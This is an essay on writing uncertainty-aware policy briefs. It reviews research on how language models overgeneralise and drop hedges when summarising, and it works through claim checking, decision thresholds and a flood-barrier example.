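Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary broadened the original by turning a result about the people in a study into a claim about a whole category of people, what happened in a trial into what happens in general, or a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over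 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one of these kinds of broad conclusion. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
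| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The count is strict enough to include a summary stating that coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat when the abstract said it "did not", a change that would mislead few readers. But the researchers applied the same rules to medical experts' summaries of 100 full articles, and the experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than the articles' own. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 55% of the models' would have.

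Asking for accuracy made most of the models worse, but a more specific instruction seems to help. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 to summarise clinical documents for another clinician or rewrite them for patients. The documents contained phrases such as "possible pneumonia". When the models mentioned a condition, they kept its original degree of certainty only 34–46% of the time. They dropped the qualifying words in about two in five cases, so that "possible pneumonia" became "pneumonia", and made statements more cautious in only 1–2%. Telling the models to preserve hedged statements improved every result, but the best was still only 63%.

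More than a third of the statements in that test were flat denials, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so some of the errors may be dropped negations rather than dropped hedges. When asked directly how certain a statement was, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. It can probably recognise many of the hedges it drops, which is a good reason to check for them in a separate step.

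Newer models still have trouble summarizing faithfully. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five collections of documents. In comparisons with each model, human judges preferred the human-written summary 66–90% of the time. They rated the human summaries more faithful and informative, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The study did not count lost qualifications separately, so it can't show whether newer models broaden claims less often.

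In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions about research papers without distortions, although they left information out. If the answers were independent, zero distortions in 75 answers is compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%. Answering a question about one paper is easier than writing a brief. In *Sci2Pol*, Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025) examined policy briefs that older models had written from papers and found missing numbers and methods, invented figures and causal claims, and vague recommendations.

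### Checking each claim against its source

Suppose the report on the insulation pilot states that insulated homes used 6% less gas in the first year than similar homes, with a standard error of 3 points. A model shortens this to "Loft insulation cuts gas use by 6%, so the government should extend the grants." That sentence broadens the finding in all three of the ways that Peters and Chin-Yee counted. A check could work as follows:

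1. Split the summary into claims that make sense on their own. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) asks for one fact per sentence, with nouns in place of words such as "it". Here the claims are that loft insulation cuts gas use, that the cut is 6%, and that the government should extend the grants.
2. Copy out every passage in the source that bears on each claim. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, reject any passage that does not appear word for word in the source, so the checking model can't invent its evidence.
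3. Ask whether the passages fully support the claim. Nothing in the pilot report supports extending the grants, so the advisor must delete that claim or label it as its own recommendation.
4. Open the citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes sources that do not exist from real sources that do not support the claim. It cites a test in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search.
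5. Compare scope and certainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) has six questions for this, such as whether the summary omits words like "may" or presents a tentative claim as definite.
6. List the qualifications in the source and look for each one in the summary. The earlier steps start from the summary, so they can miss a limitation that it leaves out altogether.

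The corrected sentence would be "Insulated homes in the pilot used about 6% less gas in the first year (95% range 0–12%)."

The first step, splitting claims into separate propositions, affects all the others. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a search is less likely to find contrary evidence when one claim combines several propositions, but splitting too finely adds noise.

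Software can do most of this work, but a department should not let it approve a brief alone. Hirsch and colleagues' checking model gave the same verdict as human judges on 76% of 50 sentences. There were six possible verdicts, so some mismatches may be about the kind of error rather than whether there was one.

The researchers tested three systems in which several AI agents search the web and write a report with citations. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences, while those that combined material made them in 17–93%, so people should check the combined material first. Many of the mistakes were missing or incomplete citations, not false statements. The share of claims with adequate citations rose by 5% when the researchers told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it original passages instead of another agent's notes.

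*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) recommends treating a model's output as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources. It also recommends making a named person accountable for each decision the model contributes to.

### The decision threshold

A faithful summary can still be too vague to help the official decide. Suppose a flood barrier costs £10 million and would prevent a loss of £40 million in a flood. If *p* is the probability of a flood during the barrier's life, the barrier prevents an average loss of *p* × £40 million, so it pays for itself if *p* is above 10/40, or 25%.

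An advisor using the IPCC's scale reports that a flood is "unlikely", which means 0–33%. The barrier would prevent an average loss of £4 million if the probability is 10% and £12 million if it is 30%, and it would be worth building only in the second case. Both probabilities count as "unlikely", so the official can't tell from the word whether to build it. The American range for the word also includes probabilities on both sides of the threshold.

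The threshold depends on facts that the official may know better than the advisor. If the barrier would stop only 80% of floods, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of a flood were above 10/32, or 31%. If a flood could kill people, the government might reasonably build at a much lower probability. An official who has the advisor's probability estimate can compare it with any of these thresholds.

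### The parts of the brief

The brief should begin with a claim precise enough to check later, including the event, the place and the dates. The dates matter because a river with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, if the years are independent. An official deciding whether the risk justifies a barrier that lasts 30 years could wrongly reject it by using the 1% figure instead of the 26%.

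The advisor should also state in the claim which people or things the evidence covers. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people research conclusions in several wordings. Laypeople interpreted unqualified statements, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", more broadly than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying even more broadly than laypeople did. "Homes in the pilot used less gas" is therefore safer than "insulation reduces gas use", whether the reader is a minister or another model.

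Every probability word in the brief needs a number or range beside it, because readers otherwise supply their own. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that most models had difficulty matching probability words to numbers they already had, and tended to choose hesitant words. The advisor should therefore choose the number first and have ordinary software look up the word. The brief should also name the lexicon used, since "unlikely" has at least three official meanings.

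An advisor's brief should state how confident the advisor is, and why, in a separate sentence. Officials can interpret "medium confidence" in many ways, but they can weigh a specific basis such as "40 years of readings from a single gauge".

The brief should include rare outcomes that would do enough damage to affect the choice. Mastrandrea and colleagues encourage IPCC authors to describe such outcomes, particularly when the harm would be large, widespread, long-lasting or irreversible. Suppose the chance of a flood is 20%, so the barrier would prevent an average loss of £8 million, which is less than the barrier costs. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a larger flood that would disable an electricity substation and cost a further £500 million. If the barrier would stop that flood too, the average loss it prevents rises by £5 million, which makes it worth building.

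The brief should include the strongest dissent and the reason for it, because the reason shows which assumption the estimate depends on. Reporting disagreement may make the advisor seem a little less credible, but hiding it would leave the official unable to question that assumption. If the estimate comes from a panel of AI models, the advisor should also report the models' first answers and the sources they had in common.

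The advisor should then name the evidence that would change the estimate and when it will arrive. Suppose, ignoring the substation, that the 20% reflects doubt about the riverbanks. There is a one-third chance they are weak, which would make the probability of a flood 40%, and a two-thirds chance they are sound, which would make it 10%. Without a survey of the banks, the government would not build, and its average cost would be £8 million. With a survey, it would build only if the banks were weak, and its average cost would fall to ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 4, or £6 million. The survey is therefore worth up to £2 million, provided no flood comes while the government waits.

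A policy can also fail because no useful evidence arrives in time. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes a 2014 British probation reform that paid private companies according to how many offenders reoffended. The data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million. A brief that had to state what evidence would change its estimate, and when that evidence would arrive, would have exposed this problem before anyone signed the contracts.

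Last comes the advisor's record on similar questions, which shows whether its 20% has meant 20% in the past.

Some of these elements have more evidence behind them than others.

| Element | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| Precise claim with dates | Inferred from the need to score forecasts, though experiments show that unqualified claims seem broader to lay readers |
| Number beside the word | Tested, mostly on the public |
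| Named lexicon | Tested, and weak unless the range is also in the sentence |
| Confidence with its basis | Partly tested: people in development work responded better to sample sizes than to confidence intervals |
| Rare, damaging outcomes | Inferred from the arithmetic of expected losses |
| Strongest dissent | Inferred, since the tests measured trust and not the quality of decisions |
| What would change the estimate | Inferred from the value of information |
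| Record on similar questions | Tested as a way to correct models, but apparently not as something to show officials |

No experiment described so far gave officials a brief with all eight elements, so the case for using the whole format is also an inference.

### One claim written twice

Here is a poor version of the advice about the barrier, for an imaginary town called Eastbank:

> Experts consider flooding in Eastbank unlikely, although some concerns remain. The evidence suggests that a barrier is not needed at this time.

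It has no dates and no number. "Some concerns" covers both a dissenting estimate and a possible loss of more than £500 million, and the second sentence turns a finding about floods into a recommendation about spending. A better version would be:

> The river is unlikely to flood Eastbank's town centre between January 2027 and December 2036 (about 20%; "unlikely" means 0–33% on the IPCC's scale). A flood would cost £40 million, so on that risk alone a £10 million barrier would not pay for itself. It would if ministers also count a 1% chance of a larger flood that would disable the substation and cost a further £500 million. Confidence is medium because the estimate uses 40 years of readings, but from a single gauge. The water company puts the chance at 35% because new housing upstream drains into the river faster. A survey of the banks in March 2027 should move the estimate to either about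 10% or about 40%. This advisor has previously given 60 possible floods a 10–30% chance, and 14 of them happened.

The brief gives the 20% figure, although a strict IPCC author would want high confidence first, because the minister has to decide about the barrier either way and can see from the second paragraph how weak the figure is.

### When to leave the probability out

Some questions don't support even a weak figure, because the processes may be too poorly understood or the event too vague for anyone to tell later whether it happened. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) addresses one such question by describing five futures for AI. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and few people lose their jobs, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The futures combine six uncertainties, including how fast AI improves,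 how widely people adopt it and how far countries cooperate. Estimating how likely each future is falls outside the report's scope.

The office's reason is that nobody knows the full range of possible outcomes, so calculating probabilities would not remove the uncertainty. The design of the scenarios gives two more reasons. The scenarios overlap, and the real future may contain parts of several, so nobody could say in 2030 which one had happened. They also assume that the British government does nothing in response, so each describes a world that is unlikely to exist.

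Officials can instead test a policy against each scenario. Suppose a department is considering a retraining scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. The table gives invented figures for the scheme's net benefit, in millions of pounds, compared with having no scheme. It covers Slow Burn and "Transformation Economy", a scenario in which many more people lose their jobs.

| Option | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy |
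|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 0 | 0 |
| Small scheme that can expand | −10 | 150 |
| Large scheme now | −80 | 200 |

The small scheme does reasonably well in both futures, though it is not the best option in either. Mastrandrea and colleagues also value information that supports such robust decisions.

Critics of this approach can reply that advisors who leave out a probability don't avoid the question, because every choice implies something about the odds. The table supports their point. If these were the only two possible futures, the small scheme would have a higher expected benefit than no scheme whenever Transformation Economy had a probability above about 6%. Above about 58%, the large scheme would have the highest expected benefit. A department that chooses the small scheme is therefore acting as if the probability is between about 6% and 58%.

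The scenarios also contain unstated judgements of probability. The 2026 scenarios build on a first edition, for which the Government Office for Science started with 32 combinations of outcomes and removed those it found implausible or incoherent. Calling a combination implausible means giving it a low probability. Experts then voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 report predicts that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030, but gives no probability range for "likely".

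The critics are right that a choice implies something about the odds, but in this example it implies only a wide range. Officials who put the chance of Transformation Economy at 15% can agree on the small scheme with officials who put it at 50%, without settling their disagreement. If some of them think the chance is 70%, the probability affects the choice, and the advisor should say so and help them estimate it rather than use scenarios to avoid the argument.

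### Length and false authority

Advice must be short enough for a busy minister to read. Gilbert recalls seeing four men in a Downing Street room make policy overnight for announcement the next morning, and they would not have read a long technical annex. A brief can include all eight elements and still be short. The Eastbank advice takes about 130 words. Its first paragraph, which has the figures needed for the decision, takes fewer than 70, and the second can go overleaf. The advisor also needs the full format only for the few claims that could change the decision.

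Making the brief shorter than this is risky, because someone will probably shorten it again. In Du and colleagues' test, the best-scoring model kept the original degree of certainty in 63% of the statements it retained. If two models with that score summarised the brief in turn and their errors were independent, only about 39% of the retained statements would keep their original degree of certainty. It is safer to write an opening paragraph so short that nobody needs to summarise it.

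Numbers can also make an advisor seem more authoritative than it should, particularly when the advisor is a language model. In the experiments with national security officials, numbers did not make the officials more eager to act, but those experiments did not involve AI. It should help to round estimates to the nearest five percentage points, except for very small risks, and to give the basis for each estimate and the advisor's track record, although nobody seems to have tested this on officials who receive AI advice.

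Expressing uncertainty only in words would not solve the problem, because officials would supply their own numbers. When the advisor has neither evidence nor a track record to support a probability, it should leave the number out and show what the best decision would be if the probability were 10% and if it were 40%.
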